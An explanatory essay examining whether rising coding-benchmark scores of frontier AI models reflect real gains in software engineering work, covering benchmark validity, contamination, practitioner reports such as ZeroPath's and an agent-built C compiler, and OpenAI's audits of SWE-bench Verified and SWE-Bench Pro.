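# Do Frontier AI Model Gains Carry Over to Real Engineering Work?

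## What would count as real progress

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large collections of text and can write computer code, among other things. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers release new ones several times a year. The announcements usually include a table of programming test scores showing that the new model beats the old one. People in the field call the most capable current models frontier models.

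Since early 2025, some people who build products with these models have disputed what the scores are worth. In March 2025, for instance, the founder of a start-up that searches code for security flaws wrote that recent releases had made little difference to its product. The dispute has continued as models have improved. The Information published *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* in October 2026. A month later, Hua (2026) objected in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* that companies and their customers treat a higher score as direct evidence that developers will get more done, an inference that researchers had hardly tested.

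### The basic terms

A model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model that works in a loop. It takes an action, such as opening a file or running a command, then reads the result and picks the next step, until it stops or finishes. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the prompts, tools and memory and controls when the work ends. The same model can do well in one scaffold and badly in another, so finding out what a model can do requires elicitation, which means putting some effort into the prompts, scaffold and computing budget.

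A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, describe how a typical coding benchmark works. Its builders take a bug that a software project has already fixed and restore the code to its state before the fix. The agent gets that code and the written bug report, and writes a change. A program then applies the change and runs automated checks, some of which failed before the change and some of which passed. The task counts as solved if they all pass afterwards, without anyone reading the code, and the score is the share of tasks solved. Hidden tests are checks that the agent cannot see while it works but that decide whether its code counts as correct.

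As benchmarks age, they commonly suffer from contamination and saturation. A benchmark is contaminated when a model has seen the tasks or their answers in training, which happens easily when both the bug and its fix are on the public internet. It is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates one model from another. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), saturation can happen within months of a benchmark's release, even if its designers expected it to stay hard for years. Saturation can mislead sceptics as easily as enthusiasts, because a company already near the maximum score on its private test will see no improvement from a new model, however good the model is.

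### Three meanings of progress

Someone who says a new model is better may mean that it scores higher on a benchmark, that it is better at that kind of task (including tasks that aren't in any benchmark), or that people and firms get more useful work done with it. Much of the dispute comes from switching between these meanings.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes a hypothetical engineering director who sees a score of 70% in a vendor's slides, concludes that the model can take over sorting incoming bug reports, and reorganises a team around it. That conclusion depends on at least two inferences, from the score to the model's ability and from that ability to useful work, and either can fail. The score may overstate the model's ability because the model had already seen some of the answers. Or the score may be accurate, but sorting bug reports at that company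 may require a different ability.

People who build benchmarks disagree about what conclusions a score can support. In Epoch AI's 2026 podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking team, says that, short of outright cheating, a model that does well on a benchmark can do similar tasks. He adds that benchmarks weren't built to measure how much this helps a person at work. His colleague Tom Adamczewski accepts this but asks what counts as a similar task. That is a fair worry, because it's hard to say how closely fixing a well-described bug in a famous public project resembles fixing one in a company's private code, where the only description is a customer's angry email.

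Researchers also need a way to measure useful work. They can count the code changes a project accepts, the hours a task takes, the freelance projects a client would pay for, or the security flaws a project's own team confirms, but each measure leaves something out. For example, a developer may finish a change sooner while a colleague spends the saved time checking it, so the firm saves no time overall.

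### Construct validity

Construct validity, an idea from psychological testing, is the extent to which a test measures what people say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it for language models as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the thing of interest, such as skill at software engineering. That skill is a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes as a quantity that nobody can measure directly the way they measure a person's height. A benchmark's builders therefore choose a task to stand for it, such as fixing a set of old bugs, and a metric, such as the share of fixes that pass the tests.

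A school exam that bans calculators uses numbers that work out neatly, because pupils must do the arithmetic by hand. Full marks show that a pupil can solve such problems when the numbers are neat, but the exam doesn't test whether they could handle the untidy figures on a real invoice. The exam is fine as long as the school claims only that it tests problems with neat numbers. An employer who reads the mark as proof that the pupil can keep accounts is assuming a skill the exam didn't test.

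*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) defines proxy displacement as the habit of treating a convenient metric as a valid measure of something complex without evidence that it is one. One of its examples is pass@k, the chance that at least one of a model's *k* attempts at a task passes the tests. People read it as a sign of good code, although code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain.

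There are statistical ways to check construct validity. Scores on two tests of the same ability should rise and fall together across models (convergent validity), and they should track each other more closely than they track tests of something unrelated (discriminant validity). The simplest model of this writes the score on benchmark *j* as a weighted sum of a few unobserved abilities plus noise:

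$$x_j = \lambda_{j1} f_1 + \lambda_{j2} f_2 + \dots + \lambda_{jk} f_k + \varepsilon_j$$

Here each *f* is an ability, each λ is the weight of that ability in the benchmark, and ε is the part of the score that the abilities don't explain. If coding scores track trivia scores as closely as they track other coding scores, we have little reason to think the coding benchmarks measure coding in particular.

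Scores from very different fields tend to rise together, and Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations. Models may have a general ability, something like IQ in people, or developers may work on every field separately before each release, for instance by buying training data for each. A general ability would probably help a user whose task is in no benchmark, while separate efforts might not. Correlations between benchmarks can't show which explanation is right, since either one would produce them. Predictive validity, or whether scores forecast how models perform outside the test, is a more telling check for the dispute about software work.

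### Four readings of the gap

If scores have gone up but a user has noticed no change, there are three sceptical explanations and one that is not sceptical. They can be called inflated scores, narrow ability, blocked ability and lagging reports.

On the inflated-scores reading, models improved less than their scores suggest. According to Ganhotra, one of the main faults is that answers leak into training data. The others are in the tests, some of which require a detail the task never mentioned, such as a function's name, or check for behaviour it never asked for. These test faults cause correct code to fail, so by themselves they lower scores. They inflate scores when combined with a leak, because a model that has seen the original fix may reproduce the unmentioned name. Weak tests inflate scores more directly. Brand and Denain point out that a change can pass the tests and still introduce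 bugs that the tests don't cover.

But a benchmark can inflate every model's score equally without creating a false impression of progress. Inflation explains apparent gains only if the newer model benefits more than the older one did. That might happen if each generation trains on a larger share of the internet, where the answers have had longer to circulate. Bean and colleagues expect contamination even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a subtler version, in which a whole field keeps the methods that raise a popular benchmark's score, until those methods fit the benchmark better than the ability it is meant to measure. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) argues that gains partly reflect a growing body of related training material, so they are real but partly shallow.

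On the narrow-ability reading, the model's improvement is real but limited to the kinds of tasks benchmarks contain. In the interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutskever, who heads the AI company SSI, that models seem smarter than their economic impact implies. One of Sutskever's two tentative explanations concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks that people have chosen and a grading signal strengthens whatever led to good attempts. He suspects that teams who want good scores on release day take inspiration from benchmarks when choosing these tasks, perhaps without meaning to, and that models carry what they learn to new situations much less well than people do. An analogy in the interview involves two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who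 practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel and Sutskever agree that the second will probably have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first.

Hua lists some software engineering skills that a narrow ability would leave out, such as working out what a vague request needs and revising code after a reviewer's comments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls abilities that are uneven in this way "jagged". Burnham observes that coding agents seem useful on plenty of tasks that don't look like benchmark tasks, which counts against the view that their abilities are narrow. This may be because companies have trained models on many more kinds of task than outsiders know of. If so, the models could still generalise poorly, but this would matter less in practice because training would have covered most of the job piece by piece.

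On the blocked-ability reading, the ability is real and broad, but something stops it from reaching the user. The scaffold may be one obstacle. A company that has spent months tuning its prompts to an older model can see little change when it switches to a stronger one. Cost is another. Brand and Denain note that some scaffolds produce several solutions to each task and select the best, which raises both the score and the cost, whereas a customer may be able to afford only one attempt. Someone also has to review the result, and that review doesn't get faster when the model writes code faster. The model may also fail to follow instructions. A security tool that lists every suspicious line, when its prompt asked only for flaws that an attacker could reach, makes the useful findings hard to spot. That last failure could be called a lack of ability, and the practical test is whether better elicitation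 fixes it.

Further model improvements may also add less to productivity than earlier ones did. In *2x, not 10x*, a programmer's essay from July 2026, O'Bryant (2026) hypothesizes that this will happen because models are already reliable enough to work in automated loops. The essay compares this to climbing stairs, where being tall enough to take one step at a time matters much more than being tall enough to take three at once. Hua suggests that developers' habits could have a similar effect, because a newer model's extra ability goes unused if they give agents only tasks that an older model could already do.

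Finally, on the lagging-reports reading, the gains are real and reach users, but the reports are out of date. A trial takes months to recruit for, run and write up, and by then its models are no longer the newest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes existing reviews, itself included, as static snapshots of a fast-moving field. People also need time to learn which tasks they can hand over. Burnham argues that if progress had stopped at GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, much economic change would still have followed as firms worked out how to use it. Adamczewski is more wary, and in 2020 would have expected models that could answer advanced science questions to affect the economy far more than they did. Adamczewski sees that as a warning about the next impressive score. A lag also becomes a weaker explanation the longer a particular model's effects fail to appear.

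### What each reading predicts

The four readings imply different results outside the familiar benchmarks. The table compares a newer, higher-scoring model with an older one. In the table, "uplift" means the change in a person's speed or output caused by access to AI tools. A randomised trial is an experiment that assigns access to the tools at random, by person or by task.

| Evidence | Inflated scores | Narrow ability | Blocked ability | Lagging reports |
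|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh tasks, written after training | The gain shrinks or vanishes | The gain holds on similar tasks and fades on unfamiliar ones | The gain holds | The gain holds |
| Expert review of the code | Little improvement | More code passes tests; reviewers accept little more of it | Better code, if the scaffold is good | Better code with each generation |
| Long paid projects | Little improvement | Improvement on tidy, well-specified projects | Improvement when budget and scaffold allow | Clear improvement |
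| Randomised trials | Little added uplift | Added uplift on benchmark-like tasks only | Little added uplift, even on tasks the model can do alone | More uplift in trials of newer models |
| Audits of live software | Few additional real flaws | More flaws of familiar kinds | Many more for expert teams, few more for ordinary users | More real flaws with each generation |

Fresh tasks are the best check on inflated scores because their answers did not exist to be leaked when the model was trained. They are a much weaker test of narrowness if they copy the format of older tasks. Audits of live software, which search for unknown security flaws in programs people already use, are also protected against leaks, and they involve a real job. But their results depend heavily on how much money and expert checking went into the search, so a specialist team could find many flaws while the ability remains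 blocked for everyone else.

A disappointing trial does little by itself to show which reading is right, because it is consistent with all three sceptical readings, and with the lagging-reports reading if the models were old. It is more informative alongside other evidence about the same models. If reviewers accept the code but developers still finish no sooner, the obstacle is probably in how people use the model. The choice of comparison also matters. Hua points out that most field studies compare developers with AI to developers without it. A large uplift in such a study would show that AI is useful, but not whether this year's model is more useful than last year's.

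## Reports from practitioners and showcase projects

The founder who complained in March 2025 was Dean Valentine, whose company, ZeroPath, sells a tool that uses language models to scan code for security flaws. Valentine (2025) published the complaint on the company's website as *On Recent AI Model Progress*. Valentine also posted it under the username "lc" on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in the AI industry, with the blunter title "Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit". Romero (2025), in *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit*, wrote that the forum version was the one that went viral. Romero thought people took the complaint more seriously because it came from an optimist.

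### The ZeroPath post

Valentine and three friends started work in June 2024, hoping to automate much of the work of penetration testers, whom companies pay to look for ways to break into their systems. Parts of their tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o until Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet that summer. Switching those parts to the new model alone pushed results on the company's private benchmark towards the maximum. The tool made fewer basic mistakes, and it described flaws and judged their severity better. The new model seemed to Valentine to be better at working out what an incomplete prompt was for.

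Over the following months, the team tried almost every major model that its developer advertised as an improvement, but none had a comparable effect. An October 2024 update that users nicknamed Claude 3.6 brought a small gain, and Claude 3.7 a smaller one. OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, made no significant difference to the benchmark or to the number of new bugs the company's developers could find. These models also did worse than Claude 3.6 at the tool's main job. Valentine credited ordinary engineering for the scanner's large improvement since August 2024. Founders of AI start-ups in other industries mostly told Valentine that they had also seen good benchmark results followed by mediocre results in their own tests.

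The post gave neither scores nor the number of tasks in the private benchmark, so readers couldn't tell how big a "minor bump" was. It explained why security scanning might be a good test of whether models' abilities generalise. The public security tests of the time used isolated blocks of code or web applications of under a thousand lines. A scanner has to navigate a codebase too large for the model to read at once, infer what the application is supposed to protect, and understand the code well enough to see where that protection fails. Valentine reasoned that a model with broadly improving abilities should get better at this even without being trained for it.

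Valentine considered three explanations, which roughly match the sceptical readings in the previous section. The first was that AI companies cheat. High scores attract investors and staff, so the companies have strong reasons to exaggerate. They also run little legal risk, because nobody has been convicted of fraud for training a model on a test and then reporting the result. Anyone could download the test questions for nearly every benchmark in OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements. Valentine guessed that cheating explained part of the gap.

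The second explanation was that the tests don't measure usefulness. An IQ score helps predict how a person will do in other parts of life, partly because people don't train for IQ tests. Developers do train models with benchmarks in mind, so a high score is weaker evidence of other abilities. Most benchmarks also resembled school exams, with self-contained puzzles and short answers, whereas an employee has to remember what happened half an hour ago. Valentine was willing to bet that the first model to saturate Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, would still be unemployable as a software engineer.

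The third explanation was that models report too many problems when they are part of a product. ZeroPath's customers are security engineers who already have far more alerts than they can handle, so they want to hear only about flaws in running software, preferably where an attacker can reach it from the internet. The team put this in its prompts, but the models followed it only some of the time. They would flag a database query as dangerous because it was assembled from pieces of text, even when no attacker could exploit it. Valentine suspected that training models to sound clever in conversation had taught them to point out possible problems instead of confirming that the code was fine. Someone chatting with a model can ignore that habit, but it causes trouble in a system that chains many model calls together. Valentine also worried that a smarter model might only make the fault harder to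 detect.

### Replies to the post

People from the large AI companies denied cheating but accepted some of the other criticism. A Google DeepMind employee wrote in the forum discussion that the company had several defences against test data leaking into training, though some might get through by accident. The employee conceded that developers work to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks, and thought most benchmarks were no longer a reasonable guide to usefulness. Another reader pointed to a private test by the search engine company Kagi, which keeps the questions offline. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53% on it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44%, so at least some of the improvement on short questions was real.

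An OpenAI employee who ran the company's model evaluations thought that by "bullshit" Valentine meant "narrow". The employee considered the evidence for large gains in mathematics and tightly specified coding overwhelming, and the public evidence for gains on broader, vaguer tasks weaker. This roughly matches the narrow-ability reading, even though the employee had reason to defend the scores.

Other readers asked whether ZeroPath could have detected an improvement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already begun to saturate the company's benchmark, and the post didn't mention whether the team had since made it harder. Saturation can't fully explain the lack of improvement, because Valentine also reported that the newer models didn't help the company's developers find more bugs.

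Another possible explanation was the scaffold. One reader asked whether ZeroPath had done more than plug each new model into software tuned to an older one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had found that OpenAI's reasoning models worked best with a substantially different scaffold. A second security specialist had seen the same pattern as Valentine, with clear gains from the Claude models and none from the others. The specialist's team couldn't yet tell whether the cause was the reasoning models or its own prompts, which it hadn't seriously adapted to them.

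The specialist had, however, found a way to reduce speculative warnings. The team required the model to give the file and line of each flaw and an input that would trigger it. A program then ran the input and checked whether execution reached the line. A line can run without being dangerous, so the check doesn't prove that a flaw is real, but a plausible description alone won't pass it. Better elicitation could therefore reduce at least some of what Valentine described.

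Valentine softened the post in response to the comments. The original had acknowledged a small gain from Claude 3.6 and none since. Valentine added the still smaller gain from 3.7 and explained that the first wording had exaggerated the company's difficulties. The revised post claimed only that one family of models was still improving at this job, but by less each time. Valentine also said that performance seemed to be levelling off below that of a human professional, though ZeroPath hadn't paid any professionals to do the same tasks.

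In mid-2025 a reader raised an apparent counterexample. XBOW, a start-up that describes its penetration tester as fully autonomous, had taken the top rank on HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report security flaws to companies, often for a reward. A reply, apparently Valentine's, dismissed this as publicity because the leaderboard counted upvotes instead of money earned, and almost all of XBOW's reports had gone to programmes that pay nothing, where it had hardly any competition. If that is right, the ranking is evidence that an automated system could find real flaws where few people were looking, but not of how XBOW would have done against experts competing for large rewards. The objection came from someone in the same business, but anyone can check it against the platform's scoring rules.

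### The winter of 2025 to 2026

Many programmers reported that coding agents suddenly improved at the end of 2025. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, has collected their posts and dates the change to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and its coding versions. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He noted a number of caveats but said agents could now keep working through large and long tasks.

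Some of these practitioners had been sceptical of coding agents. One of them, Max Woolf, wrote in the same month that Opus 4.5 and its successors were ten times better than coding models only months older, and complained that nobody could say so without sounding like a promoter. Woolf had been trying to make the models fail by giving them projects that would have taken months by hand, but they kept completing them correctly. One of these projects was a version of scikit-learn, a standard Python machine learning library, written in Rust, a language designed to prevent common memory errors.

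Paul Ford, a writer who used to run a software consultancy, tried to put a price on the change in *The New York Times*. Ford would have paid $25,000 to have a messy personal website rebuilt, and would once have charged $350,000 for a data project that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, helped finish for a friend. The second figure is what a client would have paid in 2021 for a manager, a designer and two engineers over four to six months. Ford, however, was working on evenings and weekends with no client to satisfy, and described such software as possibly flawed but credible. The example shows a large fall in the cost of getting something usable, but not that the output was worth $350,000.

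Benchmark scores gave little indication of the leap people were now reporting in their work. Just before Opus 4.5 came out, the leading scores on SWE-bench Verified, the best-known test of bug fixing, were within two points of each other. OpenAI reported 77.9% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had 77.2% and Google's new Gemini 3 Pro had 76.2%. By contrast, the complaint in early 2025 had been that scores rose while the work stayed the same.

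Willison's explanation, from January 2026, is that the models improved in small steps but crossed a threshold beyond which many harder problems became possible. Simple arithmetic shows how that could happen. Suppose a task takes 50 steps in a row and any error ruins it. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, it finishes with probability

$$P(\text{finish}) = p^{50}$$

At 97% per step the agent finishes about 22% of the time, and at 99% about 61%. On a test made of short tasks, the same improvement would raise the score by two percentage points. These numbers are only illustrative, because real agents can notice and repair some of their errors. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, makes the related point that a model that succeeds half the time on a six-hour task is nearly useless to anyone who needs three such tasks done in sequence. Kirgis, who studies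 the reliability of AI agents with colleagues at Princeton, thought it had been reasonable in the summer of 2025 to believe that progress had stalled. By March 2026 Kirgis thought that AI's practical influence was growing much faster, even though progress on some benchmarks hadn't sped up.

Both the models and the software around them changed, however. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was its first model trained to work past the limit on how much text it can consider at once, by pruning the record of its work while keeping the important parts. Claude Code's software already did something similar by summarising earlier steps. Users' reports don't show how much of an improvement came from a better model and how much from better software around it. Most users don't need to know, but the difference matters to anyone asking whether higher-scoring models cause better work.

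Valentine's experience changed as well. In the forum discussion, someone asked whether it was still the same after the release of Opus 4.5. Someone replied "Completely different" and added that the vulnerabilities "we're finding" with the latest Codex models, OpenAI's agentic coding models, were crazy. The wording indicates that this was Valentine, and the reply can't be older than late November 2025. ZeroPath's scanner has also found flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data.

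This reversal fits the view that reports lag behind the models, because people who cited the March 2025 post a year later were citing an account its author no longer held. It doesn't show that the post was wrong when Valentine wrote it, since the models of late 2024 and early 2025 may have added little to this product. The reply also included no scores, and a company that sells vulnerability scanning has a commercial interest in telling customers that the models have improved.

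Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher whom Willison (2026) quoted in February, suspects that no software problem suits language models better than finding vulnerabilities, because flaws follow patterns, a huge collection of public examples exists, and tools give immediate feedback on each attempt. Valentine had chosen the same work as a test of generalisation because it seemed far from what models trained on. If Ptacek is right, success at it is weaker evidence about the rest of software engineering than Valentine's original argument implied.

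### A compiler, a browser tool and a rewrite of curl

The most ambitious reports of 2026 describe whole programs that agents built with little human help. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described one of the first in February in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run, and much of the world's basic software is written in C. Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust, without internet access. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of Linux 6.9 for three families of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

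A simple scaffold ran each agent in a loop on its own copy of the code and restarted it whenever it finished a task. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder, so that no other agent would take it. This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. But compiling Linux was one enormous task, so all 16 agents kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini got around this with a test program that compiled most of Linux with GCC, the standard free compiler, and a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the result failed to run, Claude's compiler had mishandled something in that selection, so each agent could look for a different bug in a different set of files.

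Nobody supervised the agents as they wrote, but they relied on an environment built by Carlini, a skilled person, to check their progress. He put most of the effort into that environment and kept adding tests after watching what the agents got wrong.

The compiler still has gaps. It uses GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own output came to over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Its assembler and linker, which do the final steps of turning code into a program, were unfinished and buggy. The programs it produces run more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but mostly failed, because new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. Harshanu's independent comparison of the two compilers, *CCC vs GCC*, had to use GCC for the start-up code and all the assembly files.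 In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), whose career has largely been in compilers, judged the code competent textbook work. Carlini considered the Rust code reasonable but well short of an expert's.

Carlini had given the same project to each model in the Claude 4 series. This comparison has received less attention than the rest of the account, but it is the most useful part for the dispute about model progress. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce one that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any big real project. Opus 4.6's compiler could compile Linux. Successive models did visibly more on the same demanding task, but this was only one task, and an employee of the models' developer judged the results.

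Other programmers copied the method. Scott Chacon used it to rewrite Git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code, by having agents work until the new version passed Git's own suite of more than 42,000 tests. Willison (2026) reported in July that agents had also moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to Rust. A test suite of a million checks guided them, and other agents tried to find faults in the code. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, though Bun's developer works at Anthropic and didn't have to pay. Claude Code had been running on the new version since 17 June. It started 10% faster on Linux, and otherwise hardly anyone noticed the switch. This is better evidence of useful work than a demonstration, because an ordinary product depended on the code and kept working.

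In November 2026 someone published a Rust version of curl, the second such project that year, and its maker claimed to have spent $8,600. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, Stenberg (2026), who leads curl's development, counted 185,000 lines of C that had become 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks. He was fascinated but unimpressed. In his view, writing the code once had never been the hard part. Language models had trained on curl's source for years, the program came with thousands of tests and thorough documentation, and hundreds of other applications showed how to use it. The agents only had to convert the code and polish it until the tests passed.

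While they did so, curl's developers merged more than 300 changes, including some 200 bug fixes that neither rewrite has. Stenberg argues that users choose curl because a community has kept it stable for decades, and that it will take decades to see whether a newcomer can do the same. He also doubts the usual reason for moving to Rust. Of the 81 vulnerabilities the project confirmed in 2026 up to mid-November, he judged that 14 (17%) came from mistakes that a language like Rust would probably have prevented.

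The 200 missing fixes show that the rewrite was already out of date when it appeared, but curl averages only about 11 changes a day, and Stenberg notes that the rewriters could have agents convert each one as it appears. If that worked, keeping up would take little effort. One reader replied that 14 avoidable vulnerabilities in a year were a good reason to switch. The figure of 67 rests on the assumption that a rewrite would inherit curl's other mistakes and add none of its own, which nobody has tested. Stenberg's best point is about the specification. The compiler, the Git rewrite, the Bun port and both versions of curl all had an existing program to imitate and a large set of tests to satisfy. Most software work starts with neither, because nobody has yet decided what the program should do.

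### The limits of anecdote

A single success can show that something is possible. By February 2026, agents had written a compiler that could build Linux, which shows the task was within their reach whatever the compiler's faults. It is harder to generalize from a single disappointment, and ZeroPath's early experience shows at most that one product, with its particular prompts and scaffold, gained little from the models of that period.

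Case reports can't supply success rates, because people publish what is striking and nobody counts the rest. If each attempt at some project has a probability *p* of succeeding and *n* people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and 100 people try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. The public would then probably see an impressive success, and a company that tried the same thing would probably fail. Kirgis and colleagues found that this concern is real. When they ran models repeatedly on the same tasks, newer models were much more accurate but only somewhat more consistent in whether they succeeded. Selection also affects complaints. Valentine's conversations with other founders, for example, weren't a random sample of AI start-ups, and a founder whose product had improved had less reason to bring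 it up.

Causes are just as hard to identify, because the model, the scaffold, the tests and the user's skill usually all change from one report to the next. Carlini's series of compilers comes closest to a controlled comparison, but nobody reran the older models with the improved tests.

Most of the sources also have a commercial interest. Anthropic sells the model that wrote the compiler. ZeroPath's interest is less obvious. Valentine had hesitated to publish because the lack of progress might reflect badly on the team, but also remarked that slow progress suited a start-up whose business depended on models not yet being able to do the whole job. Such interests mainly affect which reports are published and which details they include. They don't make a report false, and the compiler's source code is public.

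Finally, people's impressions depend on what they expect and on how a model comes across. *A Bear Case*, an essay from March 2025, argues that a model can seem smarter because it has a more appealing personality. The essay guesses that this explains most of the affection for Claude 3.6, and says that users called GPT-4o much smarter after an update that seemed to have changed little except its personality. Personality could account much more easily for a feeling of getting more done than for a working compiler, and developers have misjudged even whether AI tools made them faster or slower.

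## Flaws and leaked answers in public coding benchmarks

Practitioners rarely separate the effect of a better model from that of better software around it in their reports. A benchmark can do this better because every model attempts the same tasks. By 2025, AI companies quoted scores on SWE-bench Verified more often than any other coding score. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create SWE-bench Verified, reported that many of the benchmark's tasks were faulty and that models had seen some of the answers. Five months later, OpenAI found similar faults in the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement.

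### How a SWE-bench task works

The original SWE-bench came out in 2023, with 2,294 tasks from twelve Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each task begins with an issue, which is a public report of a bug or a missing feature. The issue must have been resolved by a pull request, which is a code change proposed to the project's maintainers (the people responsible for the software). The maintainers must have accepted the pull request, and it must have added or changed some tests.

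The builders then return the project's code to its state before the pull request. The model gets this older code and the text of the issue, and has to write a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add. The task counts as solved only if the patch passes every test in two hidden groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and should still pass unless the patch breaks something.

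One task comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod` solves equations of the form $x^n \equiv a \pmod p$, but a user noticed that it missed the solution $x = 0$ when $a$ is a multiple of $p$. The model has to make the function return that solution too.

The tests are the weak point of this design. A developer wrote them to confirm one particular fix, not to judge other solutions to the same problem. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove unfair tasks by having three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and the 500 it kept became SWE-bench Verified. According to Brand and Denain, the reviewers estimated that 91% of these would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Nearly half of the 500 tasks come from one project, Django, a tool for building websites.

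### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best reported score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI audited the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the audit, in which the company tried to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It examined 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

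They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required a detail that a correct fix didn't need. For example, the tests for a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue doesn't mention that name, so a correct fix that uses a different one fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue didn't describe. The SymPy task has this fault. Its original pull request fixed three problems with `nthroot_mod`, and the tests cover all three, but the issue given to the model describes only one. The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

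It is easy to misread 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also calculates. OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model struggled with, so tests that reject correct code should be much rarer among the other 362. If all 82 tasks were impossible and all the others were sound, the highest possible score would be

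$$\frac{500-82}{500} = 83.6\%$$

The best score at the time was less than three points below that. This helps explain why the leading scores were so close in November 2025, just as many programmers were noticing a large improvement in their work.

Models have since scored well above 83.6%. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an independent leaderboard, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in September 2026. That is 485 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Most of the faulty tasks were evidently not impossible, though OpenAI had called them "extremely difficult or impossible". The score doesn't show whether the model passed them by working out from the surrounding code what the maintainers would have done, as an experienced contributor could, or by remembering what they did.

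In June 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated a much lower share of flawed tasks, between 5% and 10%. They began with 85 tasks that none of the top five entries on the leaderboard had solved, examined 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two entries had solved gives 10%. They judged tasks strictly to get an upper bound, so leniency doesn't explain why their estimate is lower than OpenAI's 16%. OpenAI probably found more flawed tasks because it examined more tasks with more reviewers. But both teams looked only at tasks that models tended to fail, so neither estimate is much evidence about tests that are too easy to pass.

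OpenAI also found evidence of contamination. It became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

The company then used GPT-5 to test whether three other models had memorized the tasks, with up to 15 turns of questions per task for each model. All three reproduced parts of some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one issue from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the text and fix of a task from little more than its ID. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have included hints in its questions, so a separate model checked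 the strongest cases for this.

These examples show that the models were trained on some of the answers, but OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model had memorized. It concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world ability and increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. That goes beyond its evidence, because a model may have memorized a fix that it could have written anyway.

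### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Tasks in SWE-Bench Pro often require changes to several files, and each comes with written requirements as well as the original issue. In OpenAI's recall tests, no model could reproduce a complete fix from the benchmark. But the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why.

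An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Investigator agents, which could run the code and the tests, examined each one several times before a researcher made the final decision. This process classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The faults included overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions, and tests that checked too little of the requested feature.

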